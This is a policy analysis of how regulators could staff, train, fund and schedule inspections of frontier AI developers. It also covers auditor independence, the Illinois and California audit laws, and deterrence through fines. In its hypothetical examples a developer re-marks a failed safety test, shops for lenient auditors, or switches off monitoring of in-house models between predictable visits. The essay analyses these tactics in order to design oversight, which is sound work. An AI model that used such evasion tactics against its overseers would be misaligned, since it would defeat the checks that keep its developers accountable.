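The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. It normally assigns at least two to a site, and specialists from its regional offices join them for particular inspections. Two residents per AI developer, or ten for five developers, would soon fall behind. A developer may alter an in-house model every few days under rules it wrote itself, whereas a reactor changes slowly and its licence sets out in detail how the operator must run it.

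Large banks have far more inspectors, who can still miss a large problem if they don't follow up on warning signs. In 2012, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervises national banks, told Congress that his office had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. That year the bank lost more than $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives that traders managed from London. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had omitted the portfolio's performance data from its standard reports, and that the examiners had failed to investigate repeated breaches of risk limits.

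Regulators tend to send more examiners to riskier firms, so it is hard to tell whether more examiners make companies behave better. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a case where the number of examiners fell for a reason unrelated to how risky the firms were. In 1983, the regional office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff chose not to go. The rules stayed the same, but for a while far fewer people enforced them. Institutions in the region responded by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital, and they became more likely to fail.

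Texas also suffered an oil and property bust in the 1980s, so the finding depends on how well the comparison separates the effects of the bust from those of losing examiners. Savings institutions were also unusually tempted to gamble, because their owners kept the profits while the government insured the deposits. Still, a frontier developer that competes on speed also has reason to take more risks if it is unlikely to be inspected. The study suggests that losing inspectors suddenly is dangerous, but it can't show how many would be enough.

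### What training adds

Some of the best evidence on training comes from factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits in which a private company checked suppliers around the world against codes of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. Teams with more training or experience reported more violations, and all-male teams reported fewer. Teams also reported fewer when a member had audited the factory before, which suggests a risk for any scheme that relies on resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant.

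The auditing company didn't assign its teams at random, so the better-trained ones may have gone to worse factories. Nobody knew the true number of violations either, and a longer list of them may include more trivial ones. A regulator can learn little about AI from the size of the effects, because spotting a blocked fire exit is much easier than judging whether a safety test was fair. Training probably matters more in AI, since an inspector who doesn't understand how a test works may not see that anything is wrong.

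Nuclear inspectors usually take up to two years to qualify. They study the rules and the technology, practise on reactor control-room simulators, accompany qualified inspectors on inspections, and then answer questions from a board. Bank examiners typically take three to five years. They take courses in subjects such as accounting and credit, work under supervision on increasingly difficult examinations, and must pass a test before they can lead an examination.

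A comparable course for AI would start with enough machine learning to follow a model from training to release. Trainees would learn to read a training log, repeat a safety test and recognise ways a company can raise its score without making the model safer, such as changing the marking rules. They would not need to know how to build a frontier model, just as a bank examiner doesn't need to know how to run a trading desk.

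The security part of the training would teach inspectors to check who can copy a model's weights, whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and whether anyone could have altered the logs. Inspectors would also have to protect the information they take away, because an inspector's laptop could become the easiest place to steal a developer's secrets from.

Inspectors need more training in interviewing than technical recruits might expect. AP reports that the European Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. An engineer who is afraid of her manager will say little in a group meeting, and a leading question can produce an answer that is worthless later. Trainees should practise asking what happened before they reveal what they already know, then checking the answer against a document.

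Inspectors would also learn to handle evidence so that it stands up in court. For each file, they should record where it came from, who provided it and when, and keep an untouched copy. If they use AI to find a suspicious message, they should keep the original message and their instructions to the AI, so that the company can challenge the result and another inspector can repeat the search.

The final examination could be an audit of a mock developer, with realistic records and a known number of planted violations. A trainee who found only half of them would have to read twice as much, like the inspector in the earlier example. The regulator could repeat the exercise every year with new violations, since knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and also use it to test its AI reviewers.

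No single person is likely to master all of this. Stein and colleagues recommend mixed teams of computer engineers, compliance specialists and experts in fields such as cybersecurity. A former bank examiner could lead the interviews and check that the minutes match the test results, and an engineer could rerun the tests. Hiring people who already have half the skills would also save time, because someone who began a two-year course in January 2027 would finish a year after the first Illinois audits begin.

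### Competing with the developers for staff

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow hiring at the EU's AI Office largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. According to tportal, the office's AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025.

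Stein and colleagues used average salaries to measure how scarce each industry's skills were. In 2024, an American deep learning engineer earned $150,000 to $182,000 on average, compared with $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant. Leading AI developers pay their best researchers many times the average for engineers.

Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at perhaps tens of thousands. If the pool were 10,000, an agency hiring 300 inspectors would need 3 per cent of it. Regulators also poach from one another. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions an early recruit who came from the UK's institute. Contracting the work to private auditors would not help much with the shortage, because they need the same people.

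Kratsios wants experts to serve "tours of duty". An engineer who would refuse a government salary for ten years may accept one for two, and she would bring current knowledge of how developers work. But if qualifying takes two years, she would leave just as she became fully useful. She might also inspect a company that later hires her. Short postings are better suited to specialists who test models than to lead inspectors, who need to remember what a company promised three years ago.

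Good researchers may accept less money in return for influence and interesting work. Both have recently been scarce at the American centre, and higher salaries would only partly make up for that. Transformer reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would soon leave for the White House.

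Money is still the easiest problem to fix. The centre receives $10 million a year, and the bill that would give it a permanent legal basis provides $20 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The budget would have to cover computing power for tests as well as salaries. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", so an inspector with too little computing power could report a dangerous model as safe.

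Fees on the industry could pay for all of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and charges to banks fund the Comptroller's office. If five developers with revenue above $5 billion each split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, or at most 0.4 per cent of its revenue. The same charge would cost a company with revenue of $500 million 4 per cent, so the fee should rise with revenue. Stein and colleagues recommend combining fees with public money, which would also make the regulator less dependent on a few companies.

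Fees would not solve the hiring problem if the agency still had to pay ordinary government salaries. In 1989, Congress let the federal bank regulators set their own pay so that they could compete for staff. A legislature that wants capable AI inspectors would probably have to do the same.

### When the check has a deadline

The number of staff matters most when a law requires a check before release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the American centre, CAISI, should have to evaluate frontier models before companies release them. Khan points out that the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

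Suppose an evaluation takes ten people a month, the deadline is also a month, and the agency has 30 evaluators. The agency can examine three models at once. If five developers each submit a model in the same month, two models are released without the evaluation the law requires. A developer that wanted to hide a problem could wait for a busy month to submit its model.

American drug regulation once had a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962. The 1938 law followed a disaster that took up most of the agency's staff. In 1937, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had begun killing patients, the agency sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover it. If an AI agency did the same after a serious incident, it would still have to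 meet its deadlines for other models. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare capacity and a pool of accredited outside experts whom the agency can call in quickly.

A legislature could also pause the evaluation deadline when the agency is short of staff, or forbid release until the evaluation is finished. A slow agency would then delay companies' releases, which it would not do under OpenAI's proposal, and this would give companies a reason to support the agency's budget. But an underfunded agency could hold up harmless models for months, including new versions that fix safety problems in old ones. Letting the agency extend its deadline only once, for a stated reason, and requiring it to evaluate urgent safety fixes first would reduce that risk, though the agency would still need enough evaluators to finish within the extension.

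## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor who depends on the audited company for her next contract has a reason to be lenient. In a large experiment in India, pollution auditors became far more honest when someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them and re-checked their work. No American state has done this for AI. Illinois and California restrict an auditor's financial ties to a developer, but both let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Newer proposals would have the state assign some auditors or send its own examiners.

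### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from Larkspur, the invented company that re-marked a failed safety test, and expects to keep the contract for four more years. The firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Larkspur will replace it if it reports the re-marking, so reporting would cost it $2 million on average. If it keeps quiet and is found out, it will lose $10 million in fines and other business. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, keeping quiet would cost it only $500,000 on average.

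A legislature can reduce what an auditor loses by reporting honestly or increase what it loses by staying silent. If the state assigned the auditor, an honest report would no longer put the contract at risk. If a second team re-checked one audit in four and always caught a false report, silence would cost the auditor $2.5 million on average, and honesty would be the more profitable choice even if Larkspur still chose the auditor.

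Few auditors would knowingly sign a false report for any of these sums. The pressure mostly affects judgement calls, such as whether a departure from the safety framework was "material", where an auditor can be generous without lying. Even if every auditor is honest, some may be stricter than others, and a developer that chooses its own auditor can ask around and hire the most lenient.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

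Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to commission outside audits since a court ordered the scheme in 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and files a report with the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The scheme did have safeguards, including limits on how many factories one auditor could take on and how many years in a row it could audit the same one.

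Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 of them under the old rules, and for two years changed several things at the other 233, which they had picked by lot:

- Each factory received an auditor assigned at random.
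- The auditor earned a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. (The going rate under the old rules was often too low for that, which suggests that some auditors had not taken them.)
- Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random fifth of the measuring points and took the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks closely.

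Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories they had been assigned to than at those that had hired them. These firms had the same skills and instruments in both places, so incompetence and bad equipment can't explain most of the false readings.

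Factories with assigned auditors also polluted less. A separate survey at the end of the experiment found that their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator saved its heavy penalties for extreme violations. The experiment changed only the reliability of the information that reached the regulator, and left the pollution limits and penalties as they were.

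The experiment changed assignment, pay and re-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only one might get a much smaller effect. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment when it reformed the audit scheme in 2015.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The most useful lesson for AI is that ordinary safeguards may do little while the client still chooses the auditor. Gujarat's auditors needed qualifications and faced limits on how long they could work for the same client, but their reports were still mostly false on the points that mattered most.

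The re-checks are much harder to copy for AI. A smokestack reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney a few days later. If the first auditor reported 140 and the second finds 300, the first reading is suspect. AI has no comparable agreed measurement. Two honest teams could study the same model for a month and disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. A regulator that punished auditors for differing from the rest would encourage them to guess what the others would write.

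Some parts of an AI audit have right answers, though. A second team can check whether the test logs for April exist, or count how many scores the company changed after the first marking. A regulator could re-check a random fifth of such facts and base part of the auditors' pay on how many they got right. It should reward accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did, because auditors paid for each violation would report too many.

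Random assignment would also work less well with so few auditors and developers. If a regulator had only four qualified auditors and drew lots every year, an auditor would have a one in four chance of returning to the same developer the next year. The auditor would therefore still have some reason to please the developer, though a weaker one. The four auditors would also know a lot about one another's work and could come to share the same idea of what a normal report looks like.

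An AI auditor depends on the company for cooperation as well as money. A factory can do little to stop a visiting auditor from measuring its chimney emissions, but an AI developer can give an auditor a lot of help or very little, and the report may not show which. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to a CalMatters story in the Long Beach Post. METR works unpaid, so that pressure can't come from its fee. Changing who pays the auditor would not address it if the company still decided whom to let in.

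### Four ways to arrange it

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay its own auditor, as most companies do for audits of their accounts. This costs the public nothing, and the developer can find an auditor who understands its technology and can start soon. Auditors also compete on quality, at least for clients who want a good audit. But a developer that wants an easy audit can shop for a lenient auditor, and the regulator can't easily tell which developers are doing this.

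The state can instead assign the auditor and send the company the bill. The company then can't shop for a lenient auditor, and the auditor's next contract doesn't depend on whether the company liked the last report. But the state has to know each auditor's strengths, so that it doesn't, for example, send a biological weapons expert to a company whose main weakness is computer security. Assigned auditors with a guaranteed supply of work may also become slow or careless, so the state needs a way to drop bad ones. And the company may still haggle over the bill, which gives it some influence over how thorough the audit is.

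Under a common fund, every developer pays a levy, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund pays the auditors, so developers no longer negotiate fees with them. The regulator can then spend more on auditing the developer that worries it most, even if that company would never have bought a thorough audit itself. Careful companies may resent subsidising the scrutiny of careless ones. A fund also does little on its own, because an auditor still has to please a company that can replace it.

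Finally, public officials can do the inspecting. They have no client to lose, they can compare all the developers with one another, and they can act on what they find. But skilled staff are scarce, and officials depend on politicians. They may worry about annoying a president, as a nonprofit auditor may worry about annoying a developer, and the American testing centre has already had to stop publishing its assessments. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry, where salaries are several times their own.

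| Arrangement | Where it exists or who proposes it | What could still bend the report |
|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Illinois, from 2028; most company accounts | Fear of losing the client; shopping for a lenient auditor |
| State assigns, company pays | An option California's experts want lawmakers to consider | Haggling over the fee; hope of a later job with the company |
| Common fund pays | The Gujarat experiment, combined with random assignment | The company's choice, unless the state also assigns |
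| Public officials inspect | Nuclear plants and large banks | Political pressure; too few experts; hope of a later job |

A regulator can combine these, as Stein and colleagues recommend when they divide the work between public staff and supervised private firms.

### Boeing and the checks it did for its regulator

A shortage of public inspectors can tempt a government to let companies check themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades let some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to approve everything. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself, under the FAA's supervision. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

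Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that the approval system had left the FAA with too little knowledge of what Boeing was doing. The committee also reported a 2016 Boeing survey, taken during the approval process, in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who did the FAA's checks said they had felt undue pressure.

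Delegation did not cause all of the trouble. FAA officials themselves decided how much training pilots would need. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about MCAS, so the training material never mentioned it. The officials had no commercial interest in the answer, but they got it wrong because they relied on what Boeing told them. American airlines had also flown very safely for years under the same system of delegated checks, so it is hard to argue that delegation always fails.

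A private auditor of an AI developer is in a better position than Boeing's checkers, since she doesn't work for the company and its managers can't block her promotion. An embedded evaluator who spends a year in the company's office and relies on its staff for every document is in a position somewhat closer to theirs. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each of the company's checkers, and it made interference with their work illegal. An AI law could likewise require a regulator to approve each auditor a developer proposes, and it could make it illegal for the developer's managers to pressure them.

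### Illinois and California on who may audit

The Illinois Act that requires annual audits from 2028 includes two rules on auditor independence. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and it may not make the payment or its amount depend on the audit's results. The auditor must also have shown competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety.

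The rule against making an auditor's payment depend on results doesn't stop a developer from paying every auditor in full and then hiring a friendlier one the next year. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but a firm that earned ten times its audit fee by selling the developer's products might argue that it had none. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically or stop an auditor from joining the company she has just examined.

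California doesn't yet require audits, but it has written more detailed rules for them. Governor Newsom signed the state's two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois's governor signed the Illinois Act, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One law creates a compulsory register, and the other creates a more selective credential.

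The register covers anyone who audits a company's internal controls for compliance with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that getting onto it will be easy. An auditor has to supply contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words and its standard procedure, and the state will say prominently that registration is no endorsement. The law gets its force from the duties that follow. A registered auditor:

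- may not take on an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence;
- may not evaluate its own work, such as a monitoring system that it designed for the company;
- may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit;
- must state in its report what it could not assess, including any material gaps in its access;
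- must keep its reports, and the evidence behind them, for at least ten years.

The ten-year rule could be useful because no American state makes developers keep their raw test logs for any set period. If the developer let the auditor copy the evidence, the auditor's file may one day hold the only surviving copy.

The twelve-month rule covers only the period before the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year afterward. The final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so she could start work at the developer days after signing the report. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to please the developer during the audit. Licensed accountants instead follow their profession's independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

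An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the violation, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General. The law also protects the auditor's employees if they report misconduct by their own firm. But the audit report goes to the company, and the law gives nobody a right to publish it.

California's other law creates a credential for independent verification organizations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write the criteria and to consider, among other things, whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay a verifier at "reasonable market rates" but not on terms that depend on the result. A designated verifier must report every year on any change in the funding that bears on its independence.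 The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, and lapses in a verifier's own cybersecurity are among the grounds to consider.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, calls the framework voluntary, so a developer's main legal reason to use it is that an audit may help in court.

The Governor of California's order of 18 September brought the agency's deadlines forward but did not change the date of the ban on unregistered auditors. According to Mondaq, the ban still takes effect at the start of 2029.

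| Step | Date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for independent verification organizations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

For just over a year, then, the register may be open while unregistered firms can still do the same work.

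### Accenture, METR and who counts as independent

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays Accenture for the work. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators responded with an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses.

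History supports the letter's position. An auditor that also sells other services to a client can lose far more than the audit fee by writing an unwelcome report. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

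Accenture could answer that it is harder to intimidate than a small nonprofit. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it would survive the loss of one client, while a research group with two or three developers to study might not. It can also supply more people than the nonprofits. These advantages are real, but they come from Accenture's size, so it would keep them if it gave up the joint business that the letter complains about. The evaluators who signed the letter would presumably also gain from a rule that excluded large consultancies, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

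Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, so neither state's rules apply to it. If the audit were compulsory, the Illinois ban might not cover a joint business group unless a court read "financial interest" broadly. California's wording fits such a group much better because it includes any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. Even there, someone would have to complain and the agency would have to investigate.

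METR avoids the problem by refusing to take developers' money. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, and took no fee from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, though it accepted free computing credit. Anthropic has said the standards for funding evaluators aren't settled, and it is discussing pilots in which other nonprofits would use their own money.

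A compulsory audit scheme would need a steady income, and donations depend on donors' interests. A developer could also object that a nonprofit whose donors worry about AI catastrophes has a reason to find danger, just as a firm paid by the developer has a reason to find none. This objection wouldn't refute any particular finding, but a legislature that made such audits compulsory would have to answer it.

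Even if an auditor refuses payment, the contract may still let the company control the text of the report. The dispute Reuters reported in October, over how far Anthropic and OpenAI could edit what evaluators publish, concerned both paid and unpaid evaluators. An unpaid auditor who needs the company's permission to publish may be less independent in practice than a paid auditor who doesn't. A law on independence should therefore cover publication as well as money, but neither Illinois nor California has given auditors a right to publish their own reports.

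### Proposals to take the choice away

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that had criticised California's reliance on trust, has the most detailed plan for changing who chooses the auditor. Its August 2026 paper, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that federal officials do all the examining at first. The plan would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Teams of officials would test the models, and a standing group like the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks would examine each company's safety practices.

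Private verifiers would begin examining developers for a type of risk only after an official had certified that enough capable verifiers existed for it. Each developer would then have two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by an accredited verifier it chose. If the market matured further, private verifiers could do both, with the developer choosing one verifier and the government assigning the other. Officials would still carry out a share of examinations to maintain their skills. Private verifiers could check whether a company had followed its safety framework, but only officials would judge whether the framework was good enough.

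All fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. Verifiers and government teams would rotate, with limits on moving between them and the developers. A marked difference between the two examinations would trigger a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. This closely resembles the Gujarat re-checks. Because there is no agreed measurement, a verifier wouldn't be punished merely for disagreeing.

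ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. The cap can't be very low because there are so few developers. A verifier whose only clients were five developers would get at least 20 per cent of its revenue from one of them. ARI accepts that the cap must depend on the size of the market.

The plan needs a lot of people. It names five types of risk, including cyberattacks and automated AI research, so five developers would need 50 private examinations in each cycle at the final stage. Before that stage, the government would have to do the work with staff it doesn't have, though ARI wants to give it special hiring and pay powers. ARI says a healthy market of verifiers doesn't exist today and may never emerge, so it designed the plan to work without one. That is a strength if Congress pays for the examiners, but otherwise developers would face little actual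 examination by the government.

California's experts were more cautious in November. According to the Long Beach Post, they recommended that the state be able to revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence, and that it "consider" having officials assign the evaluations. They also proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. A company that bought a more thorough audit would therefore pay a larger surcharge. A levy on revenue would raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

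Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom has since had bills drafted and, on 23 November, asked lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office. Companies may fight having auditors assigned to them harder than any other part of the package, since they now choose their own. In 2010, after credit-rating agencies had given top marks to mortgage investments that later collapsed, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate such investments. The final law called for a study first, and the companies that issue the investments still choose who rates them.

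## How often must inspectors come, and what penalties make visits count?

Even an honest auditor will change little if the developer expects to gain more by breaking the rules than it would lose if caught. By that measure, the fines in the American state laws are far too small to deter a large developer, however often inspectors come. The EU's maximum fine could deter one even if visits were rare. But companies also comply for reasons other than money, and two field experiments with factories suggest that visits can work without huge fines if inspectors choose the right sites and act on what they find.

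### When a violation doesn't pay

Economists usually reason about this with a condition that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. Let G be the company's gain from a violation, v the chance that anyone checks, d the chance that the check finds the violation, and F the penalty. The violation doesn't pay if

v × d × F > G

Suppose Larkspur, the invented company that re-marked a failed safety test, has an annual turnover of $50 billion and gained $50 million by releasing its model without the extra safeguards. An auditor comes every year, so v is 1, and she has a 30 per cent chance of finding the re-marking, so d is 0.3.

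| Fine | F | Expected cost to Larkspur | Cost if the auditor were certain to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.3 million | $1 million |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| EU ceiling, 3 per cent of turnover | $1.5 billion | $450 million | $1.5 billion |

The Illinois fine is too small to deter Larkspur, even with better inspectors. If the auditor were certain to find the re-marking, Larkspur would pay $1 million and still be $49 million ahead. At a 30 per cent chance of detection, only a fine above about $167 million would deter it, which is a third of one per cent of its turnover. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the auditor could come at random once every eight years on average and the violation would still be unprofitable.

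The EU figure is a maximum, however. If the European Commission fined Larkspur only 0.1 per cent of turnover, or $50 million, the expected cost would be $15 million and the violation would be profitable again. Auditors can also wrongly accuse companies. If Larkspur had a 10 per cent chance of the same $1.5 billion fine even when it complied, compliance would save it $300 million on average instead of $450 million. Vague rules make such mistakes more likely, which is unfair and weakens deterrence.

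### The fines in the four laws

| Law | Largest fine | Who pursues it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The Attorney General, in court | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The Attorney General, in court | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | The same as New York | The Attorney General, in court | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
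| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | Since August 2026 |

The penalty limit in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* covers false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own safety framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Even that maximum would have cost Larkspur only an expected $3 million.

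Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that developers could face "substantial fines". A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 0.002 per cent for Larkspur. The Attorney General could seek more by counting each false statement or missing report as a separate violation. If there were a 30 per cent chance of all the violations being exposed, Larkspur would have to commit 57 of them before the expected fines, at Illinois rates, exceeded its $50 million gain.

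The Illinois General Assembly lets the Attorney General seek the same fine from a developer that fails to get its annual audit. A thorough audit might well cost more than $1 million, since the six-day investigation at OpenAI used $400,000 in computing credit alone. A developer that failed to file the state's required disclosure statement would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The EU applies the same 3 per cent ceiling on fines to a provider that withholds documents or refuses access to a model as to one that breaks the underlying rules. This is sensible because a company will hide evidence if the fine for hiding it is lower than the fine for what it would reveal.

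By late November 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws.

### What the formula leaves out

The fine is only part of what a company stands to lose. If L is the company's other losses, the violation doesn't pay when v × d × (F + L) exceeds G. Under the Illinois fine, Larkspur's other losses would have to be at least $166 million to make the violation unprofitable.

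They could easily be that large. A business customer who learned about the re-marking might switch to a competitor. A regulator that can stop sales can do even more damage. If Larkspur made a fifth of its revenue in the EU and had to suspend those sales for a month, it would lose about $830 million. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model may therefore deter a developer more than an ordinary fine would.

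Companies also face lawsuits under other laws. The Illinois Act doesn't let private citizens sue over violations of the Act, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the claims concern public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

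Penalties for unfair practices in California are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can also order a company to change its conduct. Nuisance claims can be expensive. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle one brought by ten Californian cities and counties over lead paint. But that paint had poisoned children for decades, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a court might find much less harm for OpenAI to remedy.

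The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker. Larkspur would need several employees to go along with the re-marking, and some of them probably joined because they care about safety. Any of them could refuse or tell someone. On the other hand, the manager who approved the release may have collected a bonus and left before the company pays the fine.

A small fine may even make people less willing to comply. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents saw the fine as payment for a service, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. AI companies are very different from parents, but a developer's lawyers could similarly come to treat a $1 million fine as the price of skipping an audit.

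### Why visits should be hard to predict

Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied the contest between inspectors and the people they inspect, originally to help with arms control. If the regulator never visits, the developer gains by breaking the rules, and if the developer always breaks them, the regulator should always visit. But then the developer complies, the visits seem a waste of money, and the regulator cuts back. Neither side can settle on one choice, so each ends up acting partly at random.

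In the simplest version of this inspection game, the regulator visits just often enough to make the developer indifferent between obeying and cheating, at v = G ÷ (d × F). The developer cheats just often enough for a visit to be worth its cost. If a visit costs c and finding a violation is worth B to the public, the developer's chance of cheating is c ÷ (d × B). If a visit costs $2 million, finding a violation is worth $40 million and the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the developer cheats about one time in six.

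Because the fine doesn't appear in the developer's equation, raising it doesn't reduce cheating if the regulator decides each time whether a visit is worthwhile. It only lets the regulator visit less often. A law can reduce cheating by setting a minimum rate of visits, so that inspectors keep coming even when everything seems fine. At the EU's maximum fine, a fixed rate slightly above one visit in nine years would deter Larkspur. American law requires federal inspectors to examine underground mines at least four times a year.

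The timing of visits matters too. If inspectors visit Larkspur four times a year on known dates, Larkspur can switch off the monitoring of its in-house models for two weeks between visits to speed up a project. If the inspectors instead pick four weeks at random, they have about a 15 per cent chance of being there during those two weeks. The chance rises to about 70 per cent if the monitoring is off for 13 weeks, so random visits are much better at catching long violations than short ones. Tamper-proof logs make up for some of this, because an inspector can see in June that somebody switched off the monitoring in March.

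Even an unannounced visit gives some warning. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, guards radioed staff when inspectors arrived, which gave the miners underground time to correct or hide problems. An explosion killed 29 people there in April 2010, and a jury later convicted the mine's head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings. Staff at an AI developer could warn each other in seconds. When International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors are already at a nuclear site, the agency can demand access to other buildings there at two hours' notice. Embedded evaluators could use a similar power at an AI company.

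A regulator can also announce the date of a visit without revealing what inspectors will check. *Certified Safe* proposes that officials re-run a representative sample of a developer's safety experiments without saying in advance which ones, so that the developer would have to do all of them properly. It also proposes that officials build up a set of private tests.

Some inspection work goes better with notice, because engineers need time to prepare millions of transcripts or set up access to a model, and the people being interviewed have to be in the building. A regulator could announce one long visit a year for this work and make several short, unannounced visits to check that monitoring is on and that only authorized people can access the model weights.

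### Annual audits and visits after an event

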